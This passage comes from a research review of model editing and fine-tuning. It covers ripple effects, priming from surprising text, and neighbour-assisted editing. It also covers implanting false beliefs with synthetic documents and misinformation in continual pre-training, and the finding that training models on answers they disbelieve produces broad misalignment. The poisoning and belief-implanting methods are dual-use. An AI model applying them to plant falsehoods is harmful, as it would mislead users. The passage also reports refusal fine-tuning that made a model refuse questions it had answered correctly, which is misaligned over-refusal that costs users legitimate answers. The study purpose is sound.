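- **Negation.** The edited model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". GradSim between a fact and its negation is very high, so the new answer spreads to a question where it is wrong.
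- **Repeating the new answer.** Asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the model may say "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the edited fact is more similar to the one for "Syria" as an answer to the language question than to the one for "Arabic".
- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, GradSim between versions of a fact in the two languages was mostly near zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

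Qin and colleagues generally associate such failures with low GradSim, but in negation failures GradSim is high. The measure seems to predict whether two answers will change together, whether or not they logically should. An investigator would still have to work out which answers should change.

### How one surprising text spreads

GradSim requires a list of related facts to compare. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) looks for a warning sign in the new text itself. One of the paper's texts made odd claims about hurricanes and ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" for human skin, polluted water and sand, an effect the paper calls priming.

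Their data set, Outlandish, has 1,320 texts written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each contains one of 12 keywords, which are colours, places, jobs or foods, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". Every keyword appears in 110 texts that range from simple true statements to words in random order. Sun and colleagues trained on each text separately, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive small batches of other training data. They used PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and measured

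priming = average of P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)

over prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". If the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes a ratio of 100, although the model would still say the word only about once in 100 answers.

Of eight measurements taken before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in the text containing it. Priming was common when this probability was below about 0.001 and rare when it was higher. The relationship also held among the 110 texts for each keyword, so it isn't due only to some keywords being rarer than others.

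Perplexingness also uses a probability from before the edit, and the threshold corresponds to a perplexingness of about 6.9. If the same threshold applied to corrections, a model that gives "Leibniz" a probability of 0.02 would have little risk of priming, while one that gives it 0.0001 might start crediting Leibniz with other people's notation. This extrapolates from an experiment that used whole texts and mostly tested colours, places, jobs and foods.

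The spread was much weaker when the prompt was on a different theme, such as jobs instead of colours. The relationship with keyword probability was also much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data. But in training, the relationship appeared after only three presentations of a text, even with 20 batches between them.

One possible explanation is that a surprising word requires a larger change to the model. In PaLM-2, priming increased along with memorisation during the first five training steps, but Gemma and Llama didn't show this pattern. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

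The "stepping-stone" method, one of two found to reduce priming, rewrites a text so that intermediate ideas prepare the model for the surprising keyword. For example, a text about Leibniz introducing the integral sign could first describe a German philosopher who published on calculus in 1684 and wrote a long S for the Latin *summa*, and then name him, so that the name is less surprising. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this method reduced it by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Ordinary rewrites and added logical consequences helped less. This is decent evidence that the keyword's probability affects priming, though the rewrites also changed other features of the texts.

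The other method, "ignore-topk", discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and keeps the rest. It reduced priming in PaLM-2 by a median of 96% while leaving memorisation largely intact, and also worked on Gemma and Llama. This is strange, because keeping only the largest 15% of the changes had preserved both memorisation and priming.

Neither test shows that the model could still draw the right conclusions from what it had learned. The memorisation score measures only whether the model gives the keyword in the original text. A method that stops "Leibniz" from spreading to the wrong questions might also stop it from spreading to questions about the dx notation, where it belongs.

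### Using neighbouring facts to limit the damage

An editor can also include some facts that should stay the same. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an edit that changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda. The model should still give Apple as the maker of the iPhone 11.

As described earlier, ROME searches for an internal value that makes the new answer likely, and MEMIT uses a similar search. Baghel and colleagues add a term to the quantity that this search minimises:

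−log P(o | s̃, r),

where s̃ is a neighbouring subject and o is the old answer. This term gets larger if the proposed change makes "Apple" less likely as the maker of the iPhone 11, so the search looks for a value that keeps both facts in place.

The table shows the results on facts from CounterFact. Both versions repeated the edit until it met a stopping rule or reached ten rounds. PMET is an editor related to MEMIT.

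| Model and editor | Neighbouring facts kept: standard | With a neighbour | Success on rewordings: standard | With a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 52% | 86% | 38% | 36% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 63% | 81% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama-2 7B, PMET | 70% | 26% | 72% | 47% |

On the two GPT models, the extra term protected many more facts but slightly reduced generalisation. On Llama-2 it made everything worse, and the model became very poor at predicting ordinary text. Baghel and colleagues suspect that something particular to that model caused this, but they haven't identified it.

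In CounterFact, the old answer is true, so neighbouring facts with the same answer are safe to protect. When the old answer is a misconception, the model may be wrong about some of the neighbours too. If it wrongly credits Newton with both the integral sign and the dx, for example, protecting its answer about the dx would preserve half of the misconception. The neighbours should come from a reliable source, and the investigator should first check which of them the model gets wrong. For the Newton correction, a good neighbour would be the dot that Newton placed over a variable.

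### When a model stores two entities alike

If a model represents two entities in similar ways, correcting one might disturb the other. The ROME formula gives a reason to expect this. The edit is supposed to change what one module returns for the subject's key k\*, but it also changes what the module returns for any other key k:

change for k = (change for k\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Suppose C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0.8, 0.6) receives 80% of the change, while one with the key (0, 1) receives none.

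The subject in the running example is the integral sign, so its similarity to other symbols matters more here than the similarity between Newton and Leibniz. If the model stores the integral sign and the dx similarly, correcting one could help correct the other. But if it also stores Newton's dot similarly, the same edit could make the model wrongly credit the dot to Leibniz. The similarity between the two men matters more when they are the subjects. For instance, changing Leibniz's birthplace from England to Leipzig could also change Newton's.

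Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether such closeness predicts side effects in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*. Their measure, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between the activations for two facts, taken before any editing at the last token of each subject in one intermediate layer. They applied five editors to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 pairs of facts per model, with one fact in each pair edited and the other left unedited. The closer the two facts were, the more the model's predictions for the unedited fact tended to change. Rank correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

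GradSim had some predictive value here, which seems to contradict Qin and colleagues, who found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. The results may differ because Baser and colleagues measured only the size of each change, not its direction. If nearby facts change a lot but in either direction, the mix of increases and decreases could hide the relationship in Qin and colleagues' data.

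CLaRE's correlations probably overstate how well it would work in practice. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of observed changes, which tends to make a correlation stronger than it would be in a random sample. For Llama 3, the correlations are lower in a layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs (0.62 to 0.71) than in the main results (0.80 to 0.88). A large change in the model's predictions also doesn't necessarily make its answer wrong, and similar wording in two questions could make their activations more alike.

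Still, the measure finds links that a list of related facts would miss. One cluster in GPT-J contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connected facts about different subjects. Spillover can also show up as a change of topic. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a model that often presented entertainers as political figures with ties to Albania or the USSR after a ROME edit involving Tirana, the capital of Albania. A standard set of yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour had shown almost no change.

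Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence because they counted wrong answers. For facts that should have stayed the same, the model gave wrong answers more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key, and when they were in a dense group. For facts that should have changed, it answered best when the keys were moderately close. Its answers could be worse for very close facts if they needed different new answers, as when one question calls for "Leibniz" and a neighbouring one for "Germany". Huang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, because they didn't vary the closeness themselves.

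The distance between the old and new answers may also matter. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* tested this with a small model trained on 2,048 artificial entities, arranged in three rings, and relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal representations came to mirror the rings. The experimenters then used ROME to make false edits. Moving an answer one place along the ring lowered accuracy on other facts by about 2 percentage points, while moving it two places lowered accuracy by about 67 points.

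They measured the distortion of the representations as

R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖,

where D is a table of the distances between every pair of entities. Larger moves caused more distortion. A smaller test with the months of the year in Llama 3 8B found the same pattern, along with a gradual decline on a reasoning benchmark.

The experimenters also corrected facts that the small model had learned wrongly. Accuracy on other facts still fell by about 22 points on average, so replacing a false belief with a true one can still do harm. Differences in R accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy among the edited models. But R can only be measured after an edit, so it helps to explain damage and can't forecast it. The distance between the old and new answers can be measured beforehand.

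These results have opposing implications for related-entity confusion. If a model confuses Newton with Leibniz because it represents them similarly, changing an answer from one to the other requires only a small change and may do little damage. But the same similarity could make facts about Newton more likely to change when someone corrects a fact about Leibniz. An investigator therefore has to check whether the confused entities are the answers to the edited question or its subjects.

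Existing experiments only partly show whether correcting one of two confused entities disturbs the other. The association between closeness and disturbance holds across several editors, but none of the experiments selected pairs that a model was known to confuse, and a model can have similar activations for two entities without confusing them. *PersonaEdit* (2026) cites earlier evidence that edits to facts with similar subjects can interfere with each other, but it presents the link to similar activations as a hypothesis. A direct test would match pairs for closeness, include some that the model confuses and some that it doesn't, and correct one member of each pair. If the other member was damaged more in the confused pairs, a confusion matrix would improve on forecasts made from activations alone.

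## Fine-tuning a model against what it believes

Most of the side effects described so far came from editing one fact at a time. During fine-tuning, a model that believes Newton introduced the integral sign may be trained on "Leibniz" hundreds of times while it still favours "Newton". This training might not easily correct a firmly held error, and the conflict might also affect answers unrelated to calculus.

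### High-confidence errors

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied whether errors that models actually make are harder to remove when the model is confident in them. They define a delusion as a wrong answer in which the model is more confident than it is, on average, in its correct answers to the same set of questions. "High-confidence error" is a plainer name. If a model's average confidence in its correct answers is 0.80, the wrong answer "Newton" counts as a high-confidence error at 0.90 but not at 0.70.

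They tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For two of the models, the table shows what share of their TriviaQA errors were high-confidence.

| Measure of confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Agreement among samples | 32.1% | 41.9% |
| P(true) | 48.6% | 71.9% |
| Number stated together with the answer | 77.8% | 29.8% |
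| Number stated in a second step | 76.7% | 28.1% |

The larger model made fewer errors overall (24.7% of its answers, compared with 39.8%), but on three of the five measures a larger share of its errors were high-confidence.

The results vary so much partly because the threshold is an average. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in nine out of ten answers and 50% in the rest, whether or not it is right. Its average for correct answers is 90.5%, so nine-tenths of its errors count as high-confidence, even though it is no more confident in them than in its other answers. The 77.8% figure may therefore reflect how models state confidence more than what they believe. When Xu and colleagues replaced each P(true) score with its rank, which keeps the answers in the same order, the share for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 48.6% to 19.2%.

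A high-confidence error is also not yet a misconception, because the experiment asked each question in only one wording.

### Refusing, reconsidering and looking things up

A model was less likely to decline to answer a question if it had previously gotten it wrong with high confidence. Given a prompt that allowed it to say "I don't know", Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 4.3% of the TriviaQA questions it had gotten wrong with high confidence and 18.8% of the other questions it had gotten wrong. With the strictest of six prompts, the figures were 40.3% and 69.7%.

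Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to refuse. They took 10,000 TriviaQA training questions, replaced the model's wrong answers with "I don't know", and varied the proportion of these examples in the training set.

| Share of "I don't know" examples | High-confidence errors refused | Other errors refused | All questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 43.9% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 56.9% |
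| 90% | 96.2% | 99.1% | 93.4% |

The gap between the two kinds of error narrowed only as the model began to refuse almost everything. When trained on equal numbers of both kinds of example, it refused 56.9% of all questions, although it had failed to give a correct answer to only 30.7% before training. So at least 26% of all questions were ones it had answered correctly before training and now refused.

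The paper describes these errors as harder to override by fine-tuning, but the training didn't include the right answers to the questions the model had got wrong. It taught the model when to decline, and low confidence is an obvious clue, so a model would naturally learn to decline the questions it was unsure about first. Training a model to say "Leibniz" instead of "Newton" would give it a replacement answer, and its confidence in "Newton" might matter less.

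In another test, the experimenters showed each model a question with its earlier answer and asked it to look for mistakes, replying "I insist" only if it found none. Models insisted on their high-confidence errors more often than on other errors. Showing a model its own answer can make it stick to that answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma, so the test probably overstates how firmly models hold to both kinds of error. This effect doesn't explain the difference between them, because the models saw their answers in both cases.

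Looking up the facts produced a different pattern. The experimenters gave the models 20 relevant passages for each question and counted the errors again.

| Model | High-confidence errors, before and after | Reduction | Other errors, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 2.6% | 65% | 21.5% → 6.9% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% → 2.7% | 68% | 31.6% → 9.7% | 69% |
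| Mistral 7B | 14.6% → 4.1% | 72% | 31.5% → 14.2% | 55% |

High-confidence errors fell about as much as other errors in two models and more in the third, which suggests that confidence did not make errors more resistant to evidence. This fits the earlier finding that most models follow a clear passage whether or not they were certain beforehand. However, the comparison only counts each kind of error before and after, so if a model repeated a wrong answer with less confidence, that would still count as one fewer high-confidence error. Tracking each original error would show how many of the confident ones the passages corrected.

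Other models can also help find these errors. When Xu and colleagues kept only the answers that at least one of three other models shared, 59% of Llama's high-confidence errors remained, compared with 35% of its other errors. Models therefore seem to share confident errors more often, though a wrong answer key could have the same effect. Requiring all three models to agree with Llama removed most errors of both kinds but cut its accuracy from 69.3% to 31.1%.

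### How repetition turns an error into a belief

To find out where confident errors come from, Xu and colleagues trained models on questions about invented entities, which the models could not have known about. They mixed in false answers. In some versions of the training data, the false answers to a question were all the same, and in others most of them differed. When they were the same, high-confidence errors rose quickly as the amount of false data increased. Varied false answers also caused errors, but the models were less confident in them. By analogy, text that always credits Newton with the integral sign should produce a more confident error than text that credits Newton, Euler and Gauss in turn.

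Confident errors also appeared when every training answer was correct. The model made 206 high-confidence errors on 30,271 questions. Each error had on average 27 near-duplicates in the training data, meaning similar questions that shared an answer. The model had apparently learned to give one answer to a group of similar questions, including some where it was wrong. This looks much like related-entity confusion.

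The experimenters removed the training examples most closely related to these errors and trained the model again. The error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and high-confidence errors fell from 9.9% of all errors to 3.8%. But this removed about 22% of the data, and they chose the examples after seeing the errors. Removing the same number of random examples would have been a useful control. Training for longer also reduced high-confidence errors, so some of them may have come from incomplete learning.

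Invented entities can't show what happens when a model already knows the truth. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, examined this with continual pre-training, in which developers keep training a finished model on newly collected text. They used 52 well-known facts and wrote about each in the style of news reports, forum posts, academic papers and other sources. Some of the passages contained a false version, such as one in which hockey players hit a rubber ball instead of a puck. They measured belief as

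ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question).

If a model gives "puck" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" 0.2, ΔLL is about 1.1. Swapping the probabilities makes ΔLL about −1.1, because the model then gives the false answer the higher probability.

Churina and her co-authors trained four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and also counted the answers that the models wrote.

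| Share of passages that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives the figure of over 55% for all cases where at least half the passages are false, but the detailed results reach it only when at least 90% are false. Typically, between a quarter and a third of the answers matched neither version, and this share changed little, so the models were replacing true answers with false ones rather than becoming unsure. With equal numbers of true and false passages, they still gave the true answer somewhat more often, which suggests that their original beliefs had some influence on their answers.

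Beliefs also tended to change suddenly, after long periods in which nothing seemed to happen. Someone who tested a model halfway through training might conclude that the false text had done no harm.

Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts changed more than specialised ones. This is surprising because Gottesman and colleagues found that facts that had appeared often in training were harder to overwrite. However, Gottesman and colleagues put their false statements in the prompt, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A false answer may also be easier to learn when it is a common word like "ball".

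Some of the damage went beyond the 52 facts. Early in training, the models could produce fluent arguments for their false answers, such as the claim that helium has four protons. Later, the arguments turned into loops and fragments while the false answers remained. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, far more than after similar training on true text. When the experimenters asked the questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but they gave unclear answers more often than the false ones they had learned in English.

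Churina and colleagues restored a model's preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases by copying in activations, usually at a late layer, from a version that hadn't been trained on false information. This shows that the later layers could still turn the right information into the right answer. The retrained model may no longer have held that information itself, since the activations came from another model. The technique worked less well on the most strongly held false beliefs.

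These models were fine-tuned only on passages about the 52 facts. An ordinary update includes much other text, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much misinformation it would take to change a real system.

### How deeply documents can implant a fact

A model that repeats a new fact may still fail to use it. *Believe It or Not* measures how far an implanted fact behaves like one that a model learned in the normal way, which the paper calls belief depth. The experimenters implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested three aspects of each belief:

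- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in other work. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the belief survives scrutiny. They told the model that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find faults in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it over four turns.
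- Internal representation is whether a truth probe reads the false statement as true and the original one as false.

They compared synthetic document fine-tuning with AlphaEdit and with a system prompt, for which they wrote 20 versions and kept the most convincing. For the fine-tuning, they generated 40,000 documents per fact and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The prompt did well on generality, since the model applied the false fact in its code and estimates, but the model often gave the fact up when challenged. AlphaEdit did poorly nearly everywhere, and sometimes implanted one consequence of a fact without the others. Fine-tuning on documents did well on all three aspects, except with the least plausible facts.

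This experiment applied AlphaEdit to a harder task than it was designed for. Each false fact came with a story of several paragraphs, which the experimenters had to break into single-sentence edits. AlphaEdit is better suited to a correction such as changing Newton to Leibniz, so this result doesn't rule it out for simple errors. The earlier evidence on ripple effects is more relevant to those.

A standard truth probe usually classified the false fact as true in the prompted model, even though the model readily abandoned it under pressure. A high probe score for "Leibniz" is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change when the correction is still in the prompt.

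In a stricter test, the experimenters looked for any linear direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained probes on all but one fact at a time. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods. But this may not mean the model disbelieved them, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference.

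Training on rewordings of one text was enough for the model to answer direct questions about the fact, but it used the fact much less in related tasks than after training on varied documents. The false belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and longer reasoning did not remove it. In a similar experiment, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

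Fine-tuning on one subject can also make a model bring up that subject too often. A model trained on documents about a drug's approval sometimes mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this, and so did starting each synthetic document with a fixed tag that the model didn't have to learn to predict. Someone who corrects the Newton error with thousands of documents should check that the model doesn't start mentioning Leibniz in answers about algebra.

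### Sorting facts by what the model already believes

The false facts in *Believe It or Not* fall into four groups, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model learned earlier.

| Group | Example of a false claim | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Believed, and the stricter probes could not detect any of them |
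| Earlier events that could have gone otherwise | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Believed, and the probes missed three out of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly believed, but the probes detected them |
| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile, and the probes detected them |

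The last group shows that a model can act on a belief in one task and contradict it in another. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could point out the mistake when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

The experimenters also measured plausibility directly before training, by giving the model multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it assigned to the false answer. This probability predicted how well training would instill the false fact, with an r² of about 0.6 on most measures. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 gave less accurate predictions.

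This relationship is much stronger than the one Ge and colleagues found for perplexingness, but it comes from only 24 facts. The true versions of the most recent events, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were often surprising, so the model already tended to favour the false versions before training. This partly explains why these facts scored highly afterwards. A fairer test would measure whether the initial probability predicts how much the model's belief changes.

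For corrections, the prior probability of "Leibniz" is again the figure to check. Teaching a model about events after its training data ends mostly fills a gap, so success at this is weak evidence about whether a misconception can be replaced.

How the training examples present a claim can matter as much as the claim's plausibility. When the experimenters added a notice to every document stating that it was synthetic and false, the model still came to believe the more plausible claims. They then trained on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model no longer stated the false facts as its own view. They suggest that this training affected how the model plays a role without changing its usual beliefs.

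### Training a model to state what it disbelieves

A model can also learn to state a new fact while its internal activations still favour the old one. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that models in this state may start behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Their work builds on a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that training on harmful data in one narrow area could make a model misaligned more broadly, so that it gave harmful or otherwise unacceptable answers elsewhere. Villegas-Suarez and her colleagues wanted to know whether wrong answers with no harmful content could do the same.

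They worked with Qwen3.6-27B and used questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. The first experiment took four steps:

1. The model wrote wrong answers to the questions, then rewrote each one three times to make it more wrong.
2. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 1 to 10, and the experimenters divided the answers into five levels. In an example from a smaller model, the Eiffel Tower moves from Madrid to London and finally floats in the Gulf of Mexico.
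3. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each level, and another on correct answers.
4. They asked the trained models unrelated questions and counted the misaligned answers.

In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model gave the training answers less probability. The correlations were above 0.8 on test questions from Betley and colleagues and above 0.7 on questions from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The same relationship appeared in two other models.

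However, each correlation covers only five levels, and the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd. A model might become erratic from learning to write nonsense, regardless of what it believed. The single-fact experiments help with the second problem, because "Remain won the Brexit referendum" is false but not absurd.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and used a truth probe to check which ones the model already believed. They kept the 12 on which the probe clearly favoured the true version (an AUROC of at least 0.75). The rejected facts were all about events after the model's training data ended, and the probe scored 0.4 or less on them. No fact scored in between, so any cut-off in that range would have selected the same 12.

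The model then answered 120 questions about each fact under two kinds of instruction. One told it to answer incorrectly, on the basis of the false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. The other described a world in which the claim was true, along with the consequences. The fine-tuning data contained only the questions and answers, without the instructions.

After training, they measured the surviving belief in the original fact:

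surviving belief = (mean probe score of true statements − mean probe score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

Suppose the true statements score 2.0 on average, the false ones score 0.5, and the standard deviation is 1. The surviving belief is 1.5, so the model still represents the original fact as true. If the scores after a different kind of training are 0.6 and 1.0, the surviving belief is −0.4, and the model now represents the false statement as true instead. For the Newton correction, the old answer, "Newton", is the false one, so an investigator would subtract the score for "Leibniz" from the score for "Newton".

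Every model that learned from the instruction to give incorrect answers stated the false fact. Models with more surviving belief gave more misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The model trained on the Pluto fact was more misaligned than its surviving belief would predict. The paper later gives the 0.96 figure with Pluto excluded, so it may cover only the other 11 facts.

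The coherent story led to fewer misaligned answers than the instruction did on both sets of test questions for 11 of the 12 facts. For the exception, a fact about mitochondria, the two tied on the AISI questions. The difference was large for Pluto and for the world's largest ocean, but almost disappeared for some facts about recent events. Most models that learned from the story ended with a surviving belief below zero.

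Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the harm comes from a conflict between what a model states and what it represents as true. Their results support this, but the survival of the original belief can't fully explain the harm, because models trained on the story still tended to be less misaligned when both kinds of training left that belief equally intact.

The training text may explain part of the difference. The model wrote one set of answers under an order to mislead, and those answers may have carried traces of the order even after the experimenters deleted it. A classifier that counted words told the two sets apart 89.3% of the time, but only 59.6% of the time on a fact it had not seen. The experimenters also measured sycophancy, using a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to that trait, and the text written under the order scored higher on all seven facts they examined.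 The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned both a false fact and a habit of saying whatever it is told. Training on answers written by humans, or by a model that believed the claim, would help separate these explanations.

### Whether a true correction would do the same harm

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't tell a true update from a false one if both contradict what it already believes. If they are right, training a model to say "Leibniz" while it still believes "Newton" could make it misaligned, even though the new answer is correct. They didn't test this, because they selected facts the model had right.

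| Before training | Trained on the true answer | Trained on the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes the true answer | Misalignment stays near its usual level | Misalignment rises |
| The model believes the false answer | A real correction, which the experiments leave out | Also left out |

In the top row, true answers agree with the model's beliefs and false ones conflict with them, so either the falsehood or the conflict may have made the model misaligned. Only the bottom row could separate these explanations.

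There is a good argument for the paper's position. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and nothing in the text marks it as true. If a model gives "Leibniz" almost no probability and its activations represent the claim as false, an example that credits Leibniz should look much like any other wrong answer.

But a true answer is usually supported by other things the model has learned. The model may have learned that Leibniz wrote in Latin, that the integral sign is a long S, and that *summa* is the Latin word for a sum. These facts fit the correction, so the model may come to believe it as easily as it believed the coherent stories. A falsehood about Brexit conflicts with thousands of other facts about trade, passports and elections. On this view, training on a true correction would usually leave less of the model's earlier belief in place than training on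 a falsehood with the same initial probability, and so would do less harm.

The further a misconception has spread through a model's beliefs, the less they support the truth. If a model is wrong only about the integral sign, its other knowledge will probably favour Leibniz. If it also credits Newton with the dx, the manuscripts and the Latin abbreviation, the true answer conflicts with its related beliefs, much as a falsehood would. The neighbouring questions described earlier could therefore help predict the risk. A model that lacks the fact should have the least trouble, although Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test that case either.

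Researchers could fill in the bottom row of the table by implanting a false belief with synthetic documents, checking that the model holds it, and then training the model on the truth. The model might still retain its original true belief, so they would also need to repeat the test on errors that nobody had implanted. In both cases, they would measure whether the false belief survives and how often the model gives misaligned answers, and compare the results with those from training on a false answer that was equally improbable beforehand.

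For now, the results favour writing a correction as a coherent account of who did what and why, with varied documents, over drilling the model on the new answer. They are also a reason to test the corrected model with questions on unrelated subjects, because inspecting the training data is unlikely to reveal a problem. Two standard filters for harmful text flagged at most about 2% of the examples in any false-fact set, compared with at least 76% in sets of bad medical and financial advice.

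## Checking whether the old belief has gone

A model trained to answer "Leibniz" may still believe "Newton". Some fine-tuned models represented the original fact as true even while stating the new one, and many edits left related answers unchanged. After correcting a misconception, an investigator therefore has to repeat the diagnosis to check whether the old belief remains.

### Questions the correction has not used

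ROME and fine-tuning adjust a model until it gives the new answer to chosen prompts. A right answer to one of those prompts shows that the procedure worked, but it is weak evidence that the model's belief has changed. Before the correction, the investigator should divide the rewordings, neighbouring questions and probe statements from the first diagnosis into two sets, and keep one set away from whoever writes the correction. The model has already responded to the reserved set once, so the investigator can compare its answers before and after the correction.

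The modified neighbour-consistency score can be misleading after a correction, because it can fall close to zero when only the answer to the target question has changed much. Model C, in the earlier example, answered "Newton" in 93% of samples and gave neighbouring answers that fit Newton with a frequency of 0.80, for a score of 0.74. Suppose that after an edit it answers "Newton" only 2% of the time, while the neighbouring answers still fit Newton with a frequency of 0.70. The score drops to 0.014, although most of the neighbouring answers still fit the misconception. It is therefore better to report the two factors separately after a correction.

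### Contexts that bring back the old answer

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for contexts that make an edited model return to its old answer. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the question alone but the old one when certain text comes first. In their example, an edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump", but with "Joe Biden" when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

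They tried three kinds of added text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains the whole original fact. For the integral sign, these would be a few sentences about Newton's life, his name several times over, and "Did Newton introduce the integral sign?" They then calculated two measures:

- OM is the share of cases in which the model gives the old answer.
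- OP is the share of cases in which the old answer is more probable than the new one.

A model that gives Euler a probability of 0.50, Newton 0.30 and Leibniz 0.20 would answer "Euler". That case counts towards OP but not OM, so OP also includes old beliefs too weak to produce an answer.

Xie and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, all trained to follow instructions. The table gives OM for Llama on facts from CounterFact. All four editors scored 100% on the edited question.

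| Editor | After a Wikipedia summary | After the repeated answer | After the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 31% | 29% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These percentages are presumably higher than they would be for an unselected set of edits. To build the test set, Xie and colleagues took facts that the model knew, edited them with ROME, MEMIT or an older editor called MEND, and kept only the cases in which the added text had brought back the old answer. This selection doesn't explain AlphaEdit's poor results, because AlphaEdit wasn't used to choose the cases. But the editors don't always rank in the same order. On Qwen2.5-7B, the old answer came back less often with AlphaEdit than with ROME after all three kinds of text.

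To find out how the added text affected an edited model, the researchers ran the model with and without the text and copied activations from one run into the other. They found that in the earlier layers, the added text slowed the build-up of the new answer at the last token of the subject's name, although the old answer didn't overtake it there. In the later layers, certain attention heads carried information about the old answer to the end of the prompt, where the model picks its next word.

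Switching off the most active of these heads in the ROME-edited Llama model lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57% to 36% and raised that of the new answer from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore account for part of the reversal, but not all of it, since the old answer was still more probable than the new one.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge, but their experiments don't rule out the simpler possibility that the heads copy the old answer from the prompt. All three kinds of text are built from that answer, and attention heads can copy words from earlier in a prompt. A head that copied "Joe Biden" from the previous sentence would give much the same readings whether or not the model still believed that Biden was president.

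### Negated questions and true-or-false judgements

Changing the question avoids this problem, because the old answer need not appear anywhere. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tested nine recent editors, with 2,000 edits on each of four sets of questions. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The experimenters then asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and to judge whether the statement that her mother tongue is English was true. An edited model should accept the statement and avoid completing the sentence with "English".

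The table shows the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B. For the completions, only an exact match with the new answer counted.

| Question set | Gives the new answer to the plain question | Gives it to the negated question | Accepts it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |

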